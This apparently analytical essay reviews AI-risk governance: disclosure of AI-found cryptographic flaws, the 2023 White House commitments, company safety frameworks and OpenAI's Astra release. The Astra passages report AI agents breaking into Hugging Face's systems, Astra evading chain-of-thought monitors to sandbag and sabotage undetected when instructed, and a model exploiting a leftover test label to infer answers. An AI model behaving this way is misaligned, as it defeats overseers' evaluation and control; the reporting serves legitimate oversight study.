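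Some developers leave hazardous data out of a model's training. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA that it published in 2025. This approach does not depend on the developer policing users. However, *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) showed that others can partly restore the missing abilities by training the published model further. Excluding data therefore raises the skill and effort that misuse requires, but gives less protection against a capable team.

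Bengio and colleagues report that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Many of those tools come from people who never signed the 2024 commitments, so the figure mostly shows how far the norm has spread. There is very little evidence on whether signatories keep their commitments. The community has kept discussing the subject, and Rosetta Commons (2025) drew on two meetings and a survey of its members when it advised the government on biological models. But the survey collected scientists' opinions and did not check where they buy their DNA.

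### Disclosing flaws in software and in cryptography

Computer security has an older norm for dangerous findings. Someone who discovers a flaw in a program tells its maintainers privately and gives them time to fix it, usually 90 days, before publishing the details. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* describe how the two companies report flaws they find in other people's software.

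The deadline lets the finder put pressure on a maintainer who does nothing, but nobody can put similar pressure on the finder. In June 2026 the security firm VulnCheck noted that ten of Anthropic's findings had passed Anthropic's own 90-day limit without publication, and that Anthropic's policy seemed to contradict itself. AI is also straining the norm by finding flaws faster than people can fix them. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, or about one in eight. Publishing the rest on schedule would expose users to unfixed flaws.

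Anthropic and OpenAI handled a more serious discovery differently in December 2026. In a joint statement on 5 December, they announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses did not affect post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers, and urged everyone to move to it faster.

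Anthropic had been more open with other cryptographic findings. In July it published attacks on two algorithms, and its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained that the attacks did not affect any system in use. On 16 November it privately shared results on lattices, the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards, with outside cryptographers. Two weeks later it published the results, and the cryptographers released their own review. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the new attack would need vastly more computation against the current standards than the best attacks already known.

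| | Ordinary software flaw | Lattice results | Weaknesses announced in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears first | The software's maintainers | Outside cryptographers | The US government |
| When details become public | Usually after a fix or 90 days | After two weeks | No date given |
| Who can check the claim | The maintainers, then anyone | The cryptographers, then anyone | Those whom the companies or governments choose to tell |
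| What users must do | Install a fix | Continue moving to the new standards | Replace the affected algorithms |

The last row is the best argument for secrecy. Maintainers can repair a flawed program, but if an algorithm's mathematics is weak, everyone who uses it has to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Britain's timetable gives its highest-priority systems until the end of 2030, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). A 90-day deadline would have given attackers the method long before most users were safe. The advice is to upgrade regardless of which algorithm is weak, so users can act on it without the details.

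However, they cannot judge how urgent it is or which systems to move first. On 2 December the NSA, the American agency that makes and breaks codes, and two other agencies said that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA called for faster upgrades the same day. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, described a confusing process in which people filled the gaps with increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply.

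In *How to Respond Not if but When*, Knodel (2026) blamed earlier rumours about the lattice results on commentators who would not wait, and argued that responsible communication sometimes means saying nothing yet. That advice is easier to follow when the publication date is close. The lattice rumours ended within days because independent specialists could explain what Anthropic had found. For the December weaknesses, the public relies on statements from the companies and governments. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels.

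Outside checking matters because claims of this kind are hard to assess. Green (2026), in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, points out that anyone can verify a complete break by running the code, but a subtler improvement may need a formal proof and experts to confirm that the proof addresses the right question. A small group of trusted specialists could check such claims in confidence. The 21-member Cryptography Incident Review Group already advises on how to disclose a break. Confidential checking would still carry some risk of leaks. *Nature* ran a story speculating about a breakthrough four days before the lattice results came out, and the group's new website added to the rumours.

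Telling the government first also raises a conflict of interest that telling a maintainer usually does not. An agency that breaks codes could use a weakness against foreign systems while their owners did not know about it. The NSA publicly pressed for upgrades, which would close the weakness for everyone who made them. But *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that private talks had begun in the summer and that the administration had asked the companies to pause this line of work. It is unclear whether all of them did so. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA would not say whether it had made such a request. In their statement, the companies defended the research by arguing that early discovery gives defenders time and that American laboratories are not the only ones working on it.

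The companies had no published rule to follow about whom to tell first, so nobody could have punished them for breaking one, but they still had reasons to cooperate. VandeHei also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) noted in *The world is not ending* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked responsible conduct to the promises AI companies had made in the White House accord. Foreign laboratories face neither of these pressures.

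Anthropic has since extended the restrictions to its customers, forbidding them to use its models to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. It admits that its safeguards may block some legitimate mathematics. Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, argues that such limits could cripple public research on cryptography, including the work needed to replace the weakened algorithms, and give the NSA the control over the field that it has long sought. Anthropic expects the safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, but cryptographers probably account for a tiny share of sessions, so the safeguards could still affect many of them.

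## The 2023 White House commitments and how well they were kept

On 21 July 2023 President Biden met seven AI companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All seven had agreed to the same eight commitments, according to the official announcement preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

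The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the full commitments in three pages. The administration called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered substantially the same issues. There was no penalty for breaking them, and the White House set up no system to monitor them. In the most thorough check, four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford scored all sixteen companies on what they had made public by the end of 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*).

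### What the companies promised

Some parts of each commitment are much easier for an outsider to check than others.

| Commitment | Easier to check | Harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Test models, using both staff and outside experts | Whether the company publishes its testing procedures | Whether it gave each danger "significant attention" |
| Share information about risks | Whether it has joined a forum for this | What it tells the other members |
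| Protect unreleased model weights | Very little | Who has access, and how the company watches for insider theft |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Whether a reward scheme exists and covers AI models | How the company handles the reports |
| Mark AI-made audio and images | Whether the output carries a mark | Whether the mark is "robust" |
| Publish reports on capabilities and limits | Whether a report exists and covers the listed subjects | What the company left out |
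| Research risks to society | Whether it publishes research | Whether it is "empowering" its safety staff |
| Use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change | Whether it has such projects | How much is enough |

The commitments on testing, information sharing and public reporting deal most directly with risk evaluation. The companies promised to red-team every major new model within scope and to cover five subjects: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems; a model's ability to copy itself; and harms to society such as discrimination. An outsider can see whether a company has reported tests on all five, but the commitments set no minimum for the number of testers, their time or the difficulty of the tests.

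The testing commitment set no capability threshold. A company could find that its model gave real help to someone building a weapon, publish a summary and release the model anyway without breaking the commitment. In Seoul in May 2024, companies promised as a group for the first time to set thresholds. The 2023 commitments covered three of the six steps of risk evaluation, which were naming hazards, testing and disclosure. They included outside experts as testers but assigned no one to check whether companies kept the commitments.

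The promise on information sharing was weaker. Companies agreed to "work toward" it and to set up or join a forum that "can facilitate" it, so a company that joined a forum and shared nothing with the other members would arguably have complied.

The commitment to public reporting was the most specific of the three. Each report was to include the safety evaluations the company had conducted, the model's significant limitations, its effects on societal risks and the results of adversarial testing. Companies could withhold results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. That exception is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a pathogen might help an attacker, but readers may be unable to tell whether a company withheld a result for safety or never ran the test.

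The July commitments applied only to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of models already at that frontier. They left unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each later release. On the second reading, a company that always stayed slightly behind the leader would never have had to test anything. The version for the September group, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), fixed this by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best. But it also limited the list of testing subjects to those "relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

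The promises may have changed little at first. The law firm Slaughter and May noted in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the companies already red-teamed their models before release, and that the commitment didn't specify what the testing would involve or who would do it.

### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the text, and scored sixteen companies on each, for a total of 480 scores. They collected the companies' own publications, such as technical reports, policies and blog posts, and used an AI search tool to find more. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. A company scored 1 if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if they did not or if the researchers found nothing.

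Two of the researchers scored every pair separately, and all four discussed any disagreements. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs (76%), well above the roughly 50% expected if each had awarded half the points at random. The remaining scores, nearly a quarter, depended on how the group settled the disagreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

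The companies promised to give significant attention to the five subjects in their red-teaming. Wang and colleagues gave a company 1 on the indicator for the range of red-teaming only if there was evidence that it had covered all five. Google's report on its Gemini model described tests for weapons and societal risks but not for the effects of tool use, so Google scored 0. Microsoft also scored 0 because its testing framework left out self-replication. Amazon and Meta showed no evidence of testing for the effects of tool use or for self-replication. Only Anthropic and OpenAI scored 1.

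Anthropic's point is harder to justify from the researchers' published reason. They wrote that Anthropic had red-teamed for national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but did not mention tool use or self-replication, the areas where gaps had led them to deny its rivals the point. Elsewhere they note that Anthropic reported tests of autonomous replication, so the score may be right, but a stricter scorer could have passed only OpenAI.

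OpenAI came top overall with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%, or four. The abstract gives an average of 52%, although the individual scores in the published paper average 53.3%. On the indicators closest to risk evaluation, the results were:

| What the company's documents had to show | Companies that passed, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Its staff red-teamed for misuse, societal and national security risks | 7 |
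| Outside experts red-teamed its models | 8 |
| Red-teaming covered all five subjects | 2 |
| It shares non-public information with other companies | 9 |
| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| It reports what its model can do | 16 |
| It reports its model's limitations | 12 |
| It reports tests for severe dangers, such as help with weapons | 5 |
| It reports the results of adversarial testing | 5 |

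Every company described what its model could do, which helps sell the model. Fewer than a third of the companies published tests for severe dangers. Google and Meta described their adversarial testing without giving the results, although the commitment specifically covered results.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI scored highest, at 67%. The body of the paper gives an average of 22.9% because the researchers gave Palantir full marks by default, reasoning that it did not develop frontier models. That leaves ten companies at zero and the other scores unchanged.

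### Early and late signatories

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had at least 15 months before the scoring ended, so the two-month difference in signing dates probably explains little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments suited the first group's businesses better.

Signing early seems to matter less than being a large developer of frontier models with staff to test them and write reports about them. Inflection signed in July but scored 37%, below the average for companies that signed in September. The other six July signatories, which were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024, took the top six places with an average of 74.4%. The remaining ten companies averaged 40.7%.

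Forum membership also raised companies' scores directly, because the researchers accepted it as evidence on two of the information-sharing indicators. Excluding those two indicators narrows the gap between members and non-members only from about 34 percentage points to about 30.

Apple's score of 13% is a poor guide to how it would have scored with as much time as the other companies, because it signed only five months before the scoring period ended. For example, it had announced plans to label AI-generated images but had not yet shown that it was doing so.

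### How much the scores reveal

A score of zero may mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work but published too little about it. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, but failed all three testing indicators because it gave too little detail about the exercises. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI passed the indicator for external testing by taking part in the 2023 Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. The companies had promised to test every major new release, so taking part in one event is weak evidence that they kept that promise.

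Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without publishing evidence. But they argue that such prominent public pledges deserve public proof, and that scoring companies on their own disclosures is fair because each company controls what it publishes. Their argument is most persuasive for public reporting, because a company that publishes nothing breaks that commitment. It also applies to testing, because the companies had promised to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures. The researchers make their case weaker than it needs to be by naming public reporting as the only commitment that required publication.

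Wang and colleagues' reply is weakest for model weights. The companies had not promised to describe their security, and a full description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that for each weight-security indicator, at least one company had published enough to pass, so the others could probably say more without putting themselves at risk. That is a good argument for more disclosure, but it does not show that the ten or eleven companies that scored zero had left their weights unprotected.

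In 2024, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories directly what they had done, which partly addresses the problem of companies' silence. Six replied. Wang and colleagues describe the findings as broadly similar to their own, with more evidence of red-teaming and watermarking than of information sharing or public reporting.

Relying on companies' own documents can also make scores too high. *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into a single week. An unnamed whistleblower said staff had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues scored OpenAI on a later model, o1, but their method would have excluded that account even if they had scored GPT-4o. A high score is therefore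 much stronger evidence that a company described its testing well than that the tests were good.

The two sources also disagree about OpenAI's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, told Transformer in 2024 that the bounty excluded problems with the models themselves. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI credit for including them, citing a document from 2023. Overall, Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta, for example, ran bounties that excluded jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

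Wang and colleagues scored the bounty commitment too harshly in one respect. A company could keep it by either creating a new scheme for AI or adding AI to an existing one, but they made these two separate indicators, so a company that did only one scored 50%. The average score for this commitment was 34%. If either option is enough, eight of the sixteen companies kept it.

Some indicators did not apply to some companies. Eight of the sixteen had flagship models that did not produce images or audio, and the researchers gave them full marks for watermarking by default. This is the main reason watermarking had the highest average, at 92%, though the other eight still averaged about 84%. In total, companies received 36 points for promises that did not apply to them. Leaving these out lowers the overall average only slightly, from 53% to just under 50%. Anthropic, which received four of these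 points, would drop from 80% to 77%.

The choice of model also matters, because the researchers scored each company on its flagship, whether or not the July wording covered it. Microsoft's was Phi-4, a small model released in December 2024. Under the narrower reading of "current industry frontier", Microsoft had promised nothing about Phi-4. Wang and colleagues defend the choice by citing the September text, which refers to each company's most advanced model, but accept that other models may also have been covered.

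The hardest problem is that nobody knows what the companies would have done without the pledge. The search covered everything since the start of 2023, more than six months before anyone signed, and some of the evidence is even older. Salesforce received a point for protecting children based on a 2019 document about a task force it had joined, and two of Meta's points rest on documents from 2022. These points show that a company was doing what the commitment described, but the commitment cannot have caused it.

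Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, and only once, so they could not make the kind of comparison that was possible for Responsible Care. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did about each promise and what they changed because of it. These reports would help, but companies would still be judging for themselves what they would have done without the commitment.

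Several companies have published accounts of how they kept the commitments, and Wang and colleagues disagreed with some of these accounts. Meta, for example, counted publishing information about its models as information sharing, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already public. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken, but noted that this does not prove the actions were sufficient. They also recommend stating what evidence would show that a commitment had been kept, and tailoring commitments to each company's business. The White House had already begun tailoring commitments in 2024, when it gave companies different ones on sexual images made or shared without consent.

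### After the change of administration

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The companies' promises were separate from the order, and Wang and colleagues note that they "were not undone". This made little practical difference, because the government had never monitored the promises and a company could quietly stop keeping one.

It is also unclear whether the promises have expired. The companies intended them to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, but the text did not name a country or a level of government. A signatory could argue that European or state rules have already replaced some of the promises, and a critic could reply that an American pledge should last until a federal law takes effect.

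The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, wrote in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments might become "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". Supporters told Transformer that they gave policymakers a chance to see possible rules in action. An Amazon executive called them a foundation for the company's work with governments around the world. The commitments led to more promises, first in Seoul and then in the White House accord of September 2026.

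## Company safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit that Britain and South Korea hosted from Seoul, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework. According to the UK government, each framework would name the point at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced it. If its safeguards could not keep the risk below that point, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The 2023 White House commitments had not required a company to hold back a model it found to be dangerous.

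The word "develop" makes this promise demanding, because a company could break it before any customer had used the model. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the companies also agreed to be open about how they carried out the commitments and to publish their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. But each company chose its own thresholds, taking advice from governments "as appropriate", and judged for itself whether a model had crossed one. A company could therefore keep the promise without changing its practices if it set its thresholds high enough.

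### Who published a framework

Three companies had published frameworks before the Seoul announcement on 21 May 2024: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, also lists twelve companies with published frameworks in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Judging by the versions it cites, the list dates from between September 2025 and February 2026.

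| | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed in May 2024 and on METR's list | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI |
| Signed in May 2024 but not on the list | IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
| On the list but not among the first sixteen | Magic, Nvidia |

At least seven months after the deadline, METR had found no safety framework from six of the sixteen companies. The six include companies from Europe, the Middle East and Asia. Some of them may have published a framework since, or published something that METR did not count.

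### From threat model to decision

Company frameworks follow most of the steps of risk evaluation set out at the start, from threat modelling to a decision on whether to go ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026 version) show how much the details vary.

OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if there is a plausible and measurable path from a model's abilities to the harm, the harm is severe, AI makes possible something that was not possible before, and the damage would be immediate or beyond repair. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

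These criteria exclude some dangers. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, arguing that it did not meet the criteria and was better handled by OpenAI's usage rules against political manipulation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society, too, has to respond to persuasive AI, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. Google DeepMind still has what it calls an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

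OpenAI sets thresholds at two levels, "High" and "Critical". For biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat.

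Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research are harder to write. One of Anthropic's tests is whether the rate of progress has doubled. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and their methods become three times as efficient, the effective scale of their models grows 9-fold (3 × 3) in one year and 81-fold (9 × 9) in two. The rate has doubled if the 81-fold growth happens in one year. Anthropic must also think it plausible that automated research is largely responsible.

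In July 2026 Anthropic added that a model would not cross this threshold if AI were only offsetting a slowdown that had other causes, because the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement. As a result, models could do a large share of the company's research without triggering anything, unless they could replace all of its researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman AI researcher or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A threefold acceleration might therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

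In the testing step, a company tries to find the most a model can do. OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance, and experts then investigate in more depth where needed. It tests versions of the model that rarely refuse, since refusals would hide what the model can do. It treats the results as a minimum because users may later find ways to make the model do more. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its actual thresholds, to warn it that a model may reach the actual thresholds before the next full assessment.

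Anthropic's first safety policy specified some tests in advance. Since October 2024, the policy has instead required staff to argue from all the evidence that a model is far enough from a threshold. This lets staff replace outdated tests with better ones, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to show that a model failed.

Safeguards come in two main kinds, those that stop people misusing the model and those that stop them stealing it. If a model reaches High capability, OpenAI must have both in place before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI must protect it even during development, and must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Google DeepMind applies its safeguards against misuse only to outside release, because it considers its ordinary staff checks and access controls enough to prevent misuse by employees.

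People who work for the company usually make the final decision. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders accept or reject it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide in most cases. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not name. The independent analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* supports the new version's earlier warning levels and stronger security but describes its governance section as thin.

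| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Known and new chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated research and loss of control |
| Who decides | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer; in some cases also the board and a trust | Company leaders, advised by senior staff and overseen by a board committee | An unnamed internal body |
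| Outside checks | Yearly review of whether it followed its procedures; review of its risk reports in some cases | Outside testing where OpenAI thinks it is warranted and feasible | Outside experts "as needed" |
| What it publishes | A risk report every three to six months | Test results and reasons with major releases | Updated frameworks; may share findings with governments or other organisations |

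Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Otherwise, outside review is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company, asks for it. The trust must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer, who may not have a financial interest in the company and may publish criticism. Neither of the other two frameworks gives an outsider that much freedom.

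### Astra, the first model at OpenAI's Critical level

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI had to apply its strictest rules for the first time. During a hacking test, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve security. The model it would release as GPT-6 Astra was not involved in the break-in, but on the night of 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra either, and it announced this the next day (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)).

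OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had also begun monitoring Astra whenever the model used tools, and estimated that such monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered. OpenAI took these measures before any regulator required them.

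The tests combined automated benchmarks with long attempts on real software. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws in a web browser's code into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be inflated because Astra had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this version than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws.

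OpenAI's experts then asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, without giving it any ideas. It broke into the browser after 29 hours. When the experts realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, they set Astra to work on the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

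Irregular, an outside security company, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not break into any fully hardened target. OpenAI chose the stricter classification and confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It could have used Irregular's result to argue that Astra fell short, because Critical is defined partly by success against hardened systems.

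The same system card shows how uncertain thresholds can be when there is less evidence. Astra fell short of Critical on biology in all four tests that OpenAI was using for that level. In one, which involved predicting which bat coronaviruses could enter the cells of various mammals, it scored 0.45 at best, below the pass mark of 0.75. OpenAI set the pass marks after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admitted that choosing a mark was difficult for three of the tests. It also retired an older test after discovering that some versions of the model had used a label left in the testing software to work out how many correct answers to expect.

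OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were good enough. It considered the danger of a criminal using Astra and the danger of Astra attacking something without permission. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for its predecessor. The company also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in and left tempting targets within reach. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after them in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none.

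As one of the remaining safeguards, OpenAI monitors Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being noticed, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found Astra better behaved overall, and a few days after the release it added a warning that an absence of failures in testing did not prove the model reliable everywhere.

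After the Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, OpenAI's leaders found the safeguards sufficient, and the company released Astra on 3 September with its strongest cyber abilities restricted. The public card summarises a longer internal report on the safeguards, which OpenAI withheld partly because it could help attackers. Outsiders can therefore follow the reasoning but cannot check all the evidence.

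Whether OpenAI followed its own rule about halting development is debatable. It never announced a complete halt. It could argue that the rule took effect only when it confirmed the Critical finding, and by then it considered the safeguards sufficient. A stricter reader would apply the rule from 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level. A critic pointed out in 2025, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that the company had not specified what it would do at Critical. OpenAI wrote that year that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026 it still described that update as future work, and two weeks later it declared the safeguards sufficient. The framework made OpenAI slow down and explain itself, but the company was working out what the rule required while applying it.

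### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it lower its own requirements for a given kind of danger if another developer releases a model that is High or Critical in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the release has happened and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

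OpenAI defends the clause by arguing that its own caution achieves less once a similar model is available elsewhere. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, another company protects fewer people by refusing the same request. But two unguarded models can be more dangerous than one, because they may be good at different things and the second company's mistakes add to the first's. The clause also lets the least careful developer set the minimum standard for everyone.

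The clause's conditions limit the damage, especially the duty to announce the change, which would let critics and customers react. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra. However, its staff may also consider other companies' models when making an ordinary judgement about whether safeguards are sufficient, and those conditions do not apply to that judgement.

Google DeepMind's framework has a looser version. When the company assesses the risk of misuse, it may consider whether other public models have the same ability and weaker safeguards, in which case its own release is "less likely to materially increase risk". It may also accept weaker security than the framework recommends if that security matches what others apply to similar models. The company does not have to announce either decision. It argues that some protections have much less value to society unless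 the whole industry adopts them.

Anthropic made the largest change. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company's first policy, in 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. The promise did not depend on what competitors did. Anthropic had kept the substance of the promise through several revisions, while relaxing other rules.

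In October 2024, Anthropic extended the time between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It also published a list of its lapses under the first version of its safety policy, in a record of updates (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests was three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and tests in one field were not designed to leave the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk. Few companies have published anything similar, and outsiders could not have discovered most of those at Anthropic.

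In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer had to protect the models covered by it against sophisticated insiders. It began applying the standard to its models the same month. Anthropic explained that the main danger from such models came from large numbers of people misusing them, and that few employees were capable of stealing them. That may be right, but the timing shows how a company can relax a rule just as the rule is about to become a burden.

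On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause with narrower promises about "highly capable" models, meaning those past its automated-research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic now promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead of every competitor | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match their safety or do better, and to delay until it does |
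| A competitor has a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row matters most because that is when a company is under the greatest pressure to cut corners. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises do not cover. If it goes ahead mainly because rivals are no safer, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve, and it must publish its comparison with competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

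Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and more powerful models existed by the time they ended. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. It might also be impossible for one company to meet the strictest standards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

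Anthropic justified these by arguing that if a careful company stops while its competitors continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Critics disagreed about how bad the change was. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update so far. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying in conversation that the company would revise the old policy as it learned more, but never that the policy applied only if competitors adopted one too.

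The dispute is mainly about that distinction. Anthropic had always reserved the right to change its policy, so changing it broke no rule. But people who relied on the promise to pause expected it to hold when rivals were racing ahead, since it would hardly be needed otherwise. Withdrawing the promise openly was better than quietly breaking it later, but the episode is strong evidence that a company's unilateral promise to stop is unlikely to survive serious competition. The withdrawal is also in tension with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risk it could not keep below its threshold, whatever other companies did.

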